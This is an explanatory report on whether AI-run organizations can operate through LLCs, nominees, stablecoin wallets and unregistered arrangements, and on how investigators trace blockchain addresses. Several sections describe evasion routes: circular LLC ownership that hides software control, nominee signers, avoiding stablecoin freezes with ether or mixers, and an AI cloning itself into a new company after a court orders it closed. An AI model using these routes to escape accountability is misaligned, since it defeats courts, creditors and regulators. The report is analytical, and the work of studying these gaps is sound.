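Bayern also describes a version in which each company has a member. Alice forms two LLCs, A and B, with operating agreements that defer to the program. A admits B as a member, B admits A, and Alice leaves both. Tracing A's ownership then leads to B and back to A, without reaching a human.

Corporations can't do this so easily, because the Delaware Code bars a corporation from voting its own shares, including those held through another corporation it controls. LLC statutes usually have no such ban. A and B wouldn't need to vote anyway, since their operating agreements determine what they do. If Alice forms them in different states, the circular ownership is also harder to discover.

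A company can have human members and still be controlled by software. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, with a rule that any change needs the agreement of 990 of them. Twenty accept a further payment to vote no on everything. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the program keeps control. Requiring unanimity among four friends of the project could have a similar effect, although all four might change their minds.

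### Would American courts accept it?

Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period. The default is 90 days in a uniform act that several states have followed, and 180 days in New York. Bayern answers that an operating agreement can lengthen these periods, and that Virginia's statute sets no default limit. Even a dissolved LLC keeps its legal personality while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years. That delay doesn't help much, because winding up means paying the debts and closing the business, while Alice's program is supposed to keep finding customers.

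Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that a company without members is no longer an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Bayern points out that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute says when an LLC can survive without members. Some states also let people create a "shelf" LLC before it has any members. Bayern is probably right that the definition doesn't settle the matter. But a shelf LLC is expected to gain a member, which makes it very different from a company that will never have one.

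Scherer also thinks courts would reject the whole arrangement as absurd. Bayern asks how the case would reach them. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors find out who owns it eight months later, when it is worth $390,000. Letting the seller keep the money and take back the house would hardly be fair, and it isn't clear that the neighbors have any legal claim. Bayern expects judges to ask what harm the company had done, and to leave its legal form alone if it had done none.

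That argument works well against the neighbors but less well against an unpaid creditor, who does have a claim and could ask the court to make Alice pay without undoing any sale. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) notes that courts can already look behind a company when someone has used it for fraud or injustice. Bayern accepts that the state could also seek to dissolve the LLC.

Bayern's reply is a prediction about how judges would rule, but the scheme may work even if only one state accepts it. American courts generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed, so other states would probably recognize the company too. A founder could also ignore the legal argument and falsely name someone as a member in the filing. Operating agreements are private, so somebody would have to suspect the arrangement before challenging it.

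### German, Swiss and British companies

Other countries are stricter. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) compared the options available under the law at the time, and most options required a human in office.

| Form | Members | Humans in office |
|---|---|---|
| German limited company (GmbH) | Can be without any, on the prevailing view only until it is dissolved | Directors must be human |
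| Swiss corporation or limited company | At least one | At least one director or managing officer |
| Swiss foundation | Never has any | A board of trustees, normally at least three |
| UK company | At least one | At least one director |
| UK limited liability partnership (LLP) | At least two, which can be companies | None required |

A German company can lose its only member by accident, for example if the owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. German scholars have argued since 1915 about how long such a company may last. One objection is that it has no body that can make decisions, but Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could now make them. The company would still need a human director.

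Under Swiss law, the director might have little to do. A corporation's board must keep ultimate oversight but can delegate management, and nothing forbids delegating it to software. The director might be personally liable for the software's decisions, but a shareholder could promise to cover the cost. Software control would be harder to hide in a Swiss foundation, since a government authority supervises it permanently and its purpose has to benefit somebody.

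The British LLP comes closest to the American LLC. It has no board, its agreement is private, and two companies could form one and agree that it will do whatever a program decides. If they are UK companies, each needs a human director, so humans would still direct the LLP's members. Both members could also try to leave at the same time. No rule would automatically end the LLP, but nobody could sign its accounts, a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar might eventually strike it off. According to the study, an LLP that keeps its two members is more likely to succeed.

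### What a registry entry gives an algorithm

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's legal argument and finds the result alarming. A company gives an algorithm an identity that people are used to dealing with. The algorithm can then trade and accumulate wealth while its customers assume that a human is in charge. LoPucki blames four features of corporate law:

- Software can lawfully have sole control of most types of legal entity in most countries, not just American LLCs.
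- An entity can quickly move to a jurisdiction with different rules.
- Governments, especially in the United States, can't determine who controls the entities they create, and so can't tell which ones have no human controller.
- Governments compete to attract companies, and because companies can move so easily, it is virtually impossible for any one government to regulate control by algorithms.

The claim about most countries looks too broad given the 2017 study, in which only the LLP could operate without a human in office. The difference matters less in practice, because a director who approves everything the software proposes would satisfy the requirement for a human, at least on paper. Such a director also improves the concealment, since the registry then names a real person.

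The American government still can't readily tell who controls the companies formed in its states, because it has dropped its short-lived rule that domestic companies report their owners to FinCEN. Britain now requires directors and controllers to verify their identity, but this doesn't show whether a verified director actually makes the company's decisions.

LoPucki predicts that algorithmic entities will do best in crime, because they are harder to catch than people and impossible to punish. But registration helps honest businesses too. A supplier who would hesitate to deal with a blockchain address may accept an order from a storage LLC with a registered office and an agent to receive legal papers. An AI-run organization might therefore register even if it could operate without registering.

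A company's registry entry need not reveal that software controls it. A Delaware certificate doesn't show whether people or programs make the company's decisions, and the operating agreement, which might, stays private. Someone searching the registry for AI-run organizations could therefore find one without recognizing it.

An organization that starts with one registered company could add more. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that AI probably could not start an LLC because the state's rules have various "human touches" built in, according to GovTech. In Bayern's scheme, however, a human starts the first company. That company could then form others, as companies routinely do, and put software in control of them too. If the rules still required a person at some point in each filing, the software could hire one.

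### Who is in charge of companies said to be run by AI

Andon Market, a small store in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes how an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices, hires employees and posts monthly updates on the store's blog. Luna has no legal capacity to employ anyone. Under ordinary legal principles, the staff work for the people or company that opened the store, who are also responsible for what Luna does there.

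PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reported in July that the startup Skyfall AI intended to buy a company and give an AI real authority to double the company's revenue. If the purchase goes ahead, Skyfall will own the company and can overrule or replace its AI chief executive. The company's human directors or managers will keep their legal duties, whatever title the AI has.

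Courts are unlikely to let either business blame its AI. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal refused to treat an airline's chatbot as separately responsible for what it told a customer. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system had legal personality anywhere as of November 2026, and the law still attributed an AI system's actions to a person or company.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

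*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a Delaware House of Representatives draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a type of company openly managed by an AI agent. A single member would fund the company and could change the agent. The bill had not been introduced by 19 November.

AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with some exemptions from ordinary rules. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State would choose the participants, and each test could last up to two years. An applicant would have to swear that it can shut its agent down.

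The draft blocks both of Bayern's main techniques. An Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) with no member is dissolved, and one AIC can't be the member of another. The draft also addresses the concealment that worries LoPucki by requiring the company's name to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, and its public certificate to state that an AI agent manages it. Before doing business, the AIC must tell the other party who its member is and where to complain.

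However, the certificate need not name a human. Applicants to the sandbox must be Delaware entities, so the member on the certificate would be another company, whose owners may not appear in any public record. The member can appoint a human representative, whose details go to the AIC's registered agent. The committee would learn more from the application, but the draft exempts those records from public disclosure. This exemption is Quinn's main concern about transparency.

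Capital rules would give creditors some protection. An AIC's assets would have to exceed its debts plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State. If the minimum were $100,000 and the AIC owed $250,000, it would need more than $350,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or short-term securities. Stablecoins in a wallet might not count as cash.

The member must add capital when it runs short, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, this could remove most of the member's limited liability, since the member would have to contribute enough to cover a $2 million judgment against the AIC. But under another section, the AIC's debts are its own. Legislators would need to clarify which rule they intend.

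The draft also presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. In *Quoine*, the Singapore court instead looked at what the programmer knew. Under the draft, a customer suing an AIC for fraud would not have to show that a human knew about the lie.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that banning such businesses would fail, and that without a legal home they would move offshore or onto anonymous networks. Neither author is neutral, since Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee and Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. They also write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but the draft lets only the member sue in the company's name.

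Their argument is strongest for businesses that want to be legitimate and are willing to disclose that AI runs them. An organization with something to hide would have no reason to apply when it could form an ordinary LLC without mentioning AI. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents.

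Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" would require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). This would give victims someone to sue, but the promoter would lose limited liability, one of the main reasons for forming a company.

### Should AI systems have legal personality?

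Other proposals address the difficulty of deciding what counts as one AI. Thousands of copies of a model may work on the same job, each for a few minutes, so suing one of them makes little sense. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a legal person made up of a changing set of AI systems. The law would treat the A-corp as a single actor, much as it treats a company whose employees come and go.

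*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) opposes giving legal personality to current AI systems. It isn't clear which copy of a system would hold its rights and debts, or whose obligations would survive if two systems were merged. A system with no assets also couldn't pay its victims. Using a company as the legal person avoids the copying problem, but according to the paper there is little need for this, because AI developers are already legal persons and can form as many companies as they like.

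*From Slaves to Synths* adds that AI systems can take part in commerce without a new kind of legal person, and that creating one could let humans hide behind "synthetic fronts". This objection is weakest against Argentina's bill, which makes a human responsible for the debts, and strongest against an AI system that holds rights with nobody in charge of it.

Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. Even a company with plenty of capital could do this. Suppose Alice's storage LLC loses a lawsuit and a court orders it to close. Its creditors can take the servers and any remaining money, but a copy of the program could be running a new LLC the next morning, with a different name and no debts.

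## Could an AI-run organization do without registered entities?

Forming an LLC costs so little that an AI-run organization has hardly any financial reason to avoid the registry. It might still prefer to stay out, since every filing leaves a name, an address or a date for somebody to find. The argument that it could do so goes like this:

1. An organization needs to hold money, make arrangements it can depend on, and coordinate its decisions.
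2. Wallets, smart contracts and DAOs let it do these things.
3. It can buy everything else from suppliers who accept cryptocurrency and don't ask for a legal person.
4. Therefore it needs no registered entity.

This account of what an organization needs is about right, although an organization run by a single AI system has little to coordinate and could probably do without a DAO. Blockchain tools handle money and voting well, but they handle arrangements less well because someone has to report whatever happens off the ledger, which is known as the oracle problem.

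The argument depends mostly on the claim about suppliers, which anyone can check against the suppliers' terms of service. That claim is also stronger than the conclusion requires. A human is a legal person without appearing in any company registry, so a supplier that insists on a legal person may accept someone who signs in their own name.

### What suppliers ask of their customers

Computing power is the easiest thing to buy. Software can buy some services one request at a time through x402, a protocol for paying by stablecoin as part of a web request. Larger providers require an account, but some no longer require a bank card. Cloudflare's *Stablecoin payments* explains that customers can pay for its services, including running programs and storing files, in the dollar stablecoin USDC. The customer connects a wallet and signs a permit once, and Cloudflare then charges the wallet automatically.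 None of these steps requires a company. Cloudflare may reject a wallet after a screening check, in which case it suggests another wallet or payment method.

Access to AI models is nearly as easy to buy from a reseller. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), OpenRouter offers models from many developers through one account, and a customer may need to give little more than an email address to open it. Customers can spend up to $25,000 at a time, by card or from a crypto wallet. They must be at least 18; an AI agent could claim to be, but the claim would be false. OpenRouter can demand more information later and can cut off a customer at a model developer's request.

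*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of AI systems that pay for their own operation, names OpenRouter as a service where an agent could spend cryptocurrency directly. Software can no longer buy credits there by sending a payment request because the payment company Coinbase withdrew the tools involved, according to OpenRouter's *Crypto API*. Buyers have to use a web page instead, which would stop a simple script but probably not an agent that can operate a browser.

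The companies that develop the models can be stricter. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that some products and models require checks. A business may have to supply its legal name, official documents and a registration number. An individual may have to show a physical government ID and take a selfie, and can verify only one account. Customers who fail keep the access they already had. Anthropic began checking some users' IDs in April 2026, but Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the policy covers consumer accounts, not business customers or programmers who connect their own software. An organization that couldn't use the best models could still run an open one, like the Llama model behind Truth Terminal, on rented machines.

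### Hiring people

On RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, AI agents can search for people by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay when someone has done it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups and describes tasks such as checking that a shop exists or watering a tree.

There was much less work than that number suggests. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine task listings in a search of RentAHuman and a competitor on 31 May, but requesters had already canceled 404 of them. The sites labeled 676 of the 779 as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots, and those 72 came from only 20 account names. Only one listing was on the competitor's site, and another rival had none. In about 31% of the listings, requesters asked workers to prove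 their identity, so workers may have to identify themselves to a customer who stays anonymous.

The labels probably miss some automated posting. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that 99 of 303 listings collected in February had come through channels meant for software. The platform had labeled all 99 as human. People can use those channels too, so the 99 listings may include tasks that no AI decided to post. Nobody yet has good evidence of an AI system hiring a workforce on its own initiative.

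Most of this market also uses ordinary money. Of the 303 listings, 278 offered dollars, 12 euros and only 13 cryptocurrency. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the site holds payments in escrow and releases them as cryptocurrency, through the payment processor Stripe, or as platform credits. JURIST's commentator, a lawyer in Iran, found only card and bank transfers on the payment page and learned while registering that paid tasks were not available in Iran. RentAHuman is a startup with three staff and backing from Y Combinator. An agent that uses it therefore still relies on an intermediary, though one with few requirements.

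The commentator also asks whether the worker's contract is with the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform. Few workers will care when the job is a $25 errand, but someone offered six months of work has more reason to ask.

Some large businesses are refusing agents even when a known company is behind them. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, two weeks after its launch in September, and that JPMorgan Chase bars outside agents from customers' accounts. Amazon could not tell who was buying or whether that person had approved the purchase. The identity company Proof has offered websites a protocol, x401, that requires evidence of who an agent represents, tied to a government ID and a biometric signature. If many suppliers adopted something like it, an organization paying from an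 anonymous wallet would still have to show who its agent represents before buying from them.

### Function by function

| Function | Available with no legal person? | Reason | Would a human be enough, without a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Mostly | Some providers take stablecoins in advance; accounts and wallet checks cause some trouble | Yes |
| AI models | Mostly | Resellers ask for little, and open models need no account with the developer; some newer products require ID or company documents | Usually |
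| Human labor | Small tasks | People will work for payment on completion; employment, injuries and payroll taxes need an employer | Yes |
| Premises and equipment | Equipment yes, premises rarely | A seller paid in advance needs only a delivery address; a landlord needs a tenant who can be sued | Yes |
| Bank accounts | No | Banks have to identify their customers | Yes |
| Licenses | No | Authorities license someone they can hold responsible | Often, though some licenses are only for companies |
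| Insurance | No | A policy needs a policyholder who can make a claim; a reserve in a wallet is only savings | Yes |
| Land and patents | No | Only a legal person can own them | Yes |
| Court enforcement | No | Only a legal person can sue | Yes, for claims that belong to that human |

The supplier premise holds for computing power, and largely for AI models and small jobs, because these suppliers can charge in advance and stop work at any time. It fails for suppliers who have to rely on the customer for years, such as landlords, insurers and licensing offices. They need someone to pursue if things go wrong, even if they are paid in advance.

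The last column shows that one cooperative human could fill nearly every gap without forming a company. An organization can therefore need a legal person and still have no registered entity, in which case a search of company registries would not find it.

A Wyoming decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) could also fill the gaps without a filing, but it must have at least 100 members, which is more humans than the organization needs for any other purpose.

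### Ten contractors and a warehouse

Suppose an AI-run organization stores and ships goods for small online shops, which pay it $40,000 a month in stablecoins. Each month it spends $4,000 on servers and AI models, $25,000 on ten contractors who pack boxes, drive vans and answer the phone, and $6,000 on a warehouse. That leaves $5,000.

The servers are no trouble, since the organization can pay for them in advance from its wallet.

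Contractors are a manageable problem at first. Each earns $2,500 a month, so a contractor who isn't paid on Friday can stop work on Monday, having lost one week's pay, or about $580. The organization could put each week's pay into escrow to reassure them. They can work without knowing who runs the business, but they need to convert stablecoins into money they can spend.

Contractors may have claims that the weekly payment doesn't cover. One might hurt her back and want compensation, while another might argue that he was an employee all along and is owed holiday pay. JURIST's commentator thinks such claims grow stronger the more exactly an algorithm specifies the work. He or she cites the UK Supreme Court's 2021 ruling that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work tightly. A packer who gets instructions box by box could make a similar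 case. The organization can't be the employer, so lawyers would look for whoever set it up or profits from it.

To rent the warehouse, the organization could put a year's rent, $72,000, into a smart contract that releases $6,000 a month to the landlord. This protects the landlord against missed rent but not against a fire, and most landlords will want an insured tenant. The organization gets even less protection. If the landlord changes the locks in March, with $300,000 of the shops' goods inside, no court will hear the organization's complaint, and the contract will keep paying rent unless someone authorized to send it information reports the lockout.

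A better plan is to rent space by the pallet from a logistics company, in a warehouse that the company already leases and insures. The organization would need only a customer account, though the company might ask a few questions about who owns the goods. With this plan the supplier premise nearly holds, but the organization still depends on a registered company. It avoids having its own entity by paying to use someone else's, which takes part of its $5,000 margin.

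If the organization wants its own warehouse, it needs someone to sign the lease. Bob, one of the contractors, agrees to do it for $500 a month. Writing on the lease that he signs for the organization wouldn't help him much. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the summary of American law that Bayern cites, a person who knowingly contracts for a principal that does not exist or has no legal capacity generally becomes a party to the contract. Bob would then be the tenant and owe the $72,000. He would be safer forming an LLC first and having it sign the lease.

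### Nominees and limited liability

Bob uses an LLC to protect himself, which puts the arrangement back in a registry. The software gains little from limited liability. Suppose the shops win $300,000 for their lost goods and the organization has $60,000 in its wallet. They could collect at most $60,000 from the organization, whether or not it is a company, because it has no other assets. Limited liability protects Bob, whoever launched the organization, and anyone a court might call a partner.

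A company also protects a business from its owner's creditors. If Alice set up the agent, a court will probably treat the $60,000 as hers, and her former husband or her bank could then claim it for debts unrelated to warehouses. If the money belonged to an LLC, her personal creditors normally couldn't take it, although they might be able to claim the profits the LLC would have paid her. This protection is useful to an AI-run organization that is meant to survive the insolvency of the person behind it, even if limited liability is not.

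Using a nominee has its own risks. Bob controls the warehouse, and the organization can't sue him if he lets the lease lapse or sells the shelving. Its best protection is to pay him a little each month, so that he always has more to gain by cooperating than by cheating. But he may ask for a raise once he realizes how hard he is to replace.

If Bob had signed in his own name, he would appear in the landlord's, insurer's and bank's records, which are scattered and mostly private. A search of only the company registry would find nothing. An existing company that lent its name would already be in the registry, probably under a business description that doesn't mention AI.

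Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should focus on an agent's assets by making its funds subject to freezing or seizure, while keeping the people who enable the agent or benefit from it liable. Many of the tools needed to do this already exist for stablecoins.

### Who can freeze a stablecoin

Even if an organization never meets anyone like Bob, the registered company behind its stablecoins can freeze them. This typically works as follows:

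1. The issuer learns that it should block an address, usually from a court or a government agency.
2. An employee with the right key sends a transaction that adds the address to a blocklist in the stablecoin's smart contract.
3. The contract checks that list before every transfer. The address still shows its $60,000, but any attempt to send it fails.
4. If the contract allows it, the issuer can also destroy the frozen coins and create the same number for someone else, such as a theft victim.

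Nobody needs the private key or needs to know whose address it is. Our organization would be unable to pay its contractors on Friday.

Each freeze is a transaction on the public ledger, so anyone can count how often a particular issuer freezes addresses on each blockchain. But the ledger doesn't record the reason or whether an AI controlled the address, so a raw count would be of little use in judging the risk to an AI-run organization. The triggers for a freeze matter more, and the United States is still settling the law on them.

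The *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows only approved issuers to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. An approved issuer must be a "person formed in the United States" that is a bank's subsidiary or has permission from a federal or state regulator. Anyone who knowingly breaks this rule faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. From July 2028, exchanges and similar businesses may offer Americans only stablecoins from approved issuers or from some foreign issuers, which must be able and willing to obey American orders to freeze coins.

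Under the act, a "lawful order" requires an issuer to seize, freeze, burn or stop the transfer of its stablecoins. The order must come from a court or an authorized federal agency, describe the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal. A wallet address seems to meet that standard of particularity. The right of appeal would do little for an organization without legal personality, because a human or a company would have to come forward to claim the money.

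The detailed rules on freezing are not finished. FinCEN and OFAC (2026) published a proposal on 10 April, which lets each issuer choose its own technical method, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The duty to block would extend to the secondary market, meaning transfers between people who have no dealings with the issuer. The final version would take effect 12 months after the government issues it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. In October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, finished its own rules on matters such as reserves and redemption. These take effect on 18 January 2027 and leave money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

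The law firm Sidley explains that under the proposal, issuers would have to be able to freeze coins held by people who aren't their customers, but would have no duty to monitor transfers between those people. Customer checks would mostly apply to those who buy coins from the issuer or redeem them. An organization that receives stablecoins from shops and pays them to contractors does neither, so the issuer may never learn that it exists. The issuer could still freeze its coins, but the organization can probably operate for years unless someone complains.

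The organization could also hold less in stablecoins. Marino and Juels observe that a blockchain's own currency generally can't be frozen, so the organization could save in ether and swap it for stablecoins just before paying a bill. But if ether fell 30%, a reserve of $60,000 would shrink to $42,000, a little more than one month's costs. Some stablecoins have no issuing company and may have no freeze function, but suppliers are less likely to take them, and Cloudflare's stablecoin option covers only USDC. Marino and Juels also mention exchanges and stablecoins with lax identity checks, and mixers such as Tornado Cash. However, using a mixer may itself cause a supplier's screening check to reject the wallet.

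### Covering its own costs

An organization with no owner to cover its losses has to pay its own way. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period is at least equal to its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are for running AI models (C_inf), outside tools and services (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), blockchain fees (C_tx), and repeating failed work (C_retry).

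In the warehouse business, these costs might be $2,000, $300, $1,200, $50 and $450 a month, which add up to the $4,000 it spends on servers and models. The formula puts its break-even point at $4,000, but the business also pays for people and space, so it would lose money on anything below $35,000. The formula describes an agent that sells only digital work, and even that agent may face refunds, taxes and a nominee's fee.

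An agent can also run out of money even if its average revenue exceeds its costs. Suppose a digital agent with the same $4,000 of monthly costs has an equal chance each month of earning $10,000 or nothing. Its expected revenue is $5,000 a month, so it passes the test. But if it starts with $4,000 in reserve, it has a one in four chance of earning nothing in its first two months and being unable to pay its costs in the second. An ordinary company could borrow to cover the shortfall. An agent with no legal personality can't sign a loan agreement, though it could borrow from a smart contract if it had other tokens to lock up as security.

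There is little public evidence on whether real agents meet the condition. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that an agent had earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. Subtracting one from the other gives a profit of about $32, but the figures come from different systems and leave out most other costs. They add that most agents with their own wallets have relied on a single source of income, typically issuing joke tokens. Income from these tokens depends more on fashion than on useful work.

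Agents seem to have places to sell their work. AgenticAiHome's *Terms of Service* (2026), for example, describe a marketplace where agents do the work, smart contracts handle the payments, and the platform takes 1% and accepts no responsibility for quality. But a record of one agent's revenue and full costs over many months is still missing. Qu and colleagues similarly complain that existing benchmarks don't measure both. Their examples date from early 2026 or before, and agents have since become much more capable, so an agent that couldn't support itself then might manage now. They also argue that an agent needs only one profitable niche.

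A company doesn't have to fund itself while its owners are willing to cover its losses. An agent that loses $3,000 a month may be worth keeping for a business that values its work at $10,000. An organization therefore has to fund itself only if it has no sponsor, and many AI-run organizations will have one.

### Starting in a registry or on a blockchain

Most companies that let AI agents spend money will already be registered. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that such agents don't need money of their own, only permission to spend the company's. The finance department keeps the cash in one place and limits how much agents can spend, what they can spend it on and whom they can pay. The choice between card, bank transfer and stablecoin is secondary.

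A company like this keeps its registry entry, its bank account and its ability to sue, but wallets may still reduce the number of new entities it creates. A firm that wanted to try five small online businesses might once have set up five subsidiaries, and could now give five agents a wallet each. Someone counting entities would see one company both before and after the businesses launched. Wallets are a good substitute for subsidiaries that mainly hold a budget, but a poor one for subsidiaries that mainly contain risk, because a judgment against one of the five businesses could reach the money of all of them.

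Blockchains may not be the best way to do this. Allen and colleagues see promise in them because fees are low and because the technology doesn't assume, as ordinary finance does, that a human owns every account. But they also say the cryptocurrency industry has shown only that such payments work, and still has to show with numbers that they are better than conventional payments. A registered company can use whichever kind of payment is cheaper.

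An organization that begins on a blockchain can hold money, buy computing power and hire people for small jobs from its first day. A purely digital business may never need a registered entity. If it grows, it will have to deal with landlords, insurers and banks, which may require one. Large DAOs such as Arbitrum's and ENS's ended up with registered foundations, but they had members who wanted protection from liability. An organization with no human members might go longer without registering.

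A business that does anything physical would most likely use a mixture of registered and unregistered structures. Our warehouse organization would keep its wallet and its ten contractors, and Bob's LLC would hold the lease and the insurance. Each month the LLC would receive about $6,500 in stablecoins and change it into dollars at an exchange, which would have to check its customer's identity. The registry would show a small storage company, and perhaps Bob's name. The registry and the exchange might have no record of the other $33,500 a month that the shops pay, or of what decides how to spend it.

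## How investigators group addresses and put names to them

The shops pay the warehouse organization through a public ledger, so anyone can follow the whole $40,000 a month, including the part that never reaches Bob's LLC. The ledger itself shows only payments between unnamed addresses. To find out who is behind them, an investigator has to group the addresses into clusters and then link an address or cluster to a named person, company or service, which is called attribution. Anyone can cluster addresses with public data, but attribution often requires private records.

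### Grouping addresses on Bitcoin

Bitcoin payments spend their inputs whole and return the change, so investigators use two rules of thumb. Under the common-input rule, addresses that fund the same transaction probably share a controller, because each input needs its own signature. Under the change rule, one of the outputs probably goes back to the sender.

Suppose address A holds 0.4 bitcoin and address B holds 0.7. Ignoring fees, the investigator reasons as follows.

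1. A transaction spends A and B, 1.1 bitcoin in total, and sends 1.0 to address X and 0.1 to address C. By the common-input rule, A and B belong together.
2. Either X or C is probably the change. If the payment had been the 0.1, A or B alone would have covered it, and the sender would have had no reason to use both. So the payment was probably the 1.0 to X, and C is the sender's change address. The cluster is now A, B and C.
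3. A month later, another transaction spends C together with an address D. By the common-input rule, C and D belong together, and C is already in a cluster with A and B. The cluster grows to A, B, C and D.

D has never appeared in a transaction with A or B, so the investigator can link it to them only through C. X stays outside the group because it belongs to whoever received the payment.

The argument in step 2 is one of many ways to spot change. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, tested 26 of them. Some use details of the transaction itself. People often pay round amounts, so if C had received 0.0998 after fees while X received exactly 1.0, C would look like the change. Change also tends to go to an address of the same technical type as the sender's. Other tests use later transactions. Wallet programs differ in small technical settings, so C is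 probably the change if the transaction that later spends it has the same settings as the original transaction and the one that spends X does not.

Sometimes the sender unintentionally reveals which address received the change. If C had later been spent with A instead of D, the common-input rule alone would have put C in the cluster, without any guess about change.

### How 344 transactions named 1.8 million addresses

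If the investigator buys coffee from a café that gives D as its payment address, the café probably controls A, B and C too. The investigator can then infer that the café once paid 1.0 bitcoin to X, perhaps years before the coffee purchase.

In 2013, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, used this method on a large part of the Bitcoin economy. They made 344 transactions with exchanges, wallet services, shops, gambling sites and mining pools (groups that share the work and rewards of adding blocks). Since they knew which address in each transaction was theirs, they could label the other side as the service's. They also tried services that promised to disguise where coins came from, one of which stole their money.

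This gave them 1,070 labeled addresses. Clustering extended the labels to more than 1.8 million addresses, about 15% of all that had appeared on Bitcoin by then. They relied heavily on a strict version of the change rule, which counted an output as change only if its address had never appeared before and every other output went to an address that had. They also excluded newly created coins and transactions that sent change back to an input address.

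Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote that a cluster shows who controls a set of addresses, meaning who is expected to make their transactions. A wallet service controls thousands of addresses that hold its customers' money. Labeling a cluster as Mt. Gox, a large exchange at the time, therefore identified who ran the addresses but not who owned the bitcoin in them.

The purchases also corrected the clustering. The common-input rule alone split Mt. Gox into 20 clusters, probably because it divided its funds to limit the damage from a theft. The labels from the purchases showed that all 20 belonged to Mt. Gox, although nothing in those transactions linked them.

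### Ethereum and Cardano

Neither rule works on a plain Ethereum payment. Ethereum users often keep to one address, and an investigator can follow them without clustering, but it is useful against people who use several addresses.

*Tutela* (Wu, McTighe and colleagues, 2022) describes a free tool of the same name that looks for links between addresses at the point where people pay into exchanges. Its more transparent rule, which dates from 2020, is that two addresses that pay into the same deposit address probably belong to the same customer. This is because an exchange typically gives each customer a personal deposit address and forwards whatever arrives there to one of its main addresses.

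Exchanges don't normally publish their deposit addresses, so the tool has to find them:

1. It starts from a list of exchanges' main addresses.
2. It looks for an address, Z, that received ether and soon forwarded almost the same amount to one of them. The two amounts may differ by at most 0.01 ether, to allow for fees, and the forwarding must happen within 3,200 blocks, or about 11 hours.
3. It treats Z as a deposit address and groups the ordinary addresses that paid into it.

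Each match gets a confidence score:

confidence = 1 − ½ × (difference in amount ÷ 0.01) − ½ × (delay in blocks ÷ 3,200)

If Alice sends 5 ether to Z and Z forwards 4.999 ether 320 blocks later, both fractions are 0.1 and the confidence is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9. If Alice also sends funds to Z from a second address, the tool links her two addresses even if there has never been a transaction between them.

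The rule can't group addresses that never pay into an exchange. It can also wrongly group a supplier with its customer. If the warehouse organization sent its monthly $6,500 straight to the deposit address of Bob's LLC, the rule would treat the organization and the LLC as one party. That would be wrong about who controls the wallet, but the payment would still be a useful lead.

Early users of Tutela found few clusters this way, so Wu and colleagues added a second method, which compares addresses by which other addresses they transact with. It always returns a list of the closest matches, even for someone who has only one address, so its results need checking.

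Using the same private key on two blockchains creates a much firmer link. One public key can produce a Bitcoin address and an Ethereum address that look unrelated, but spending from either normally reveals that public key. Stütz, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies*, compared keys from six cryptocurrencies and found about 1.6 million that appeared on more than one, which let them extend Bitcoin clusters to Ethereum. In the example above, if the keys for A and D also control two Ethereum addresses, those two addresses belong together as well.

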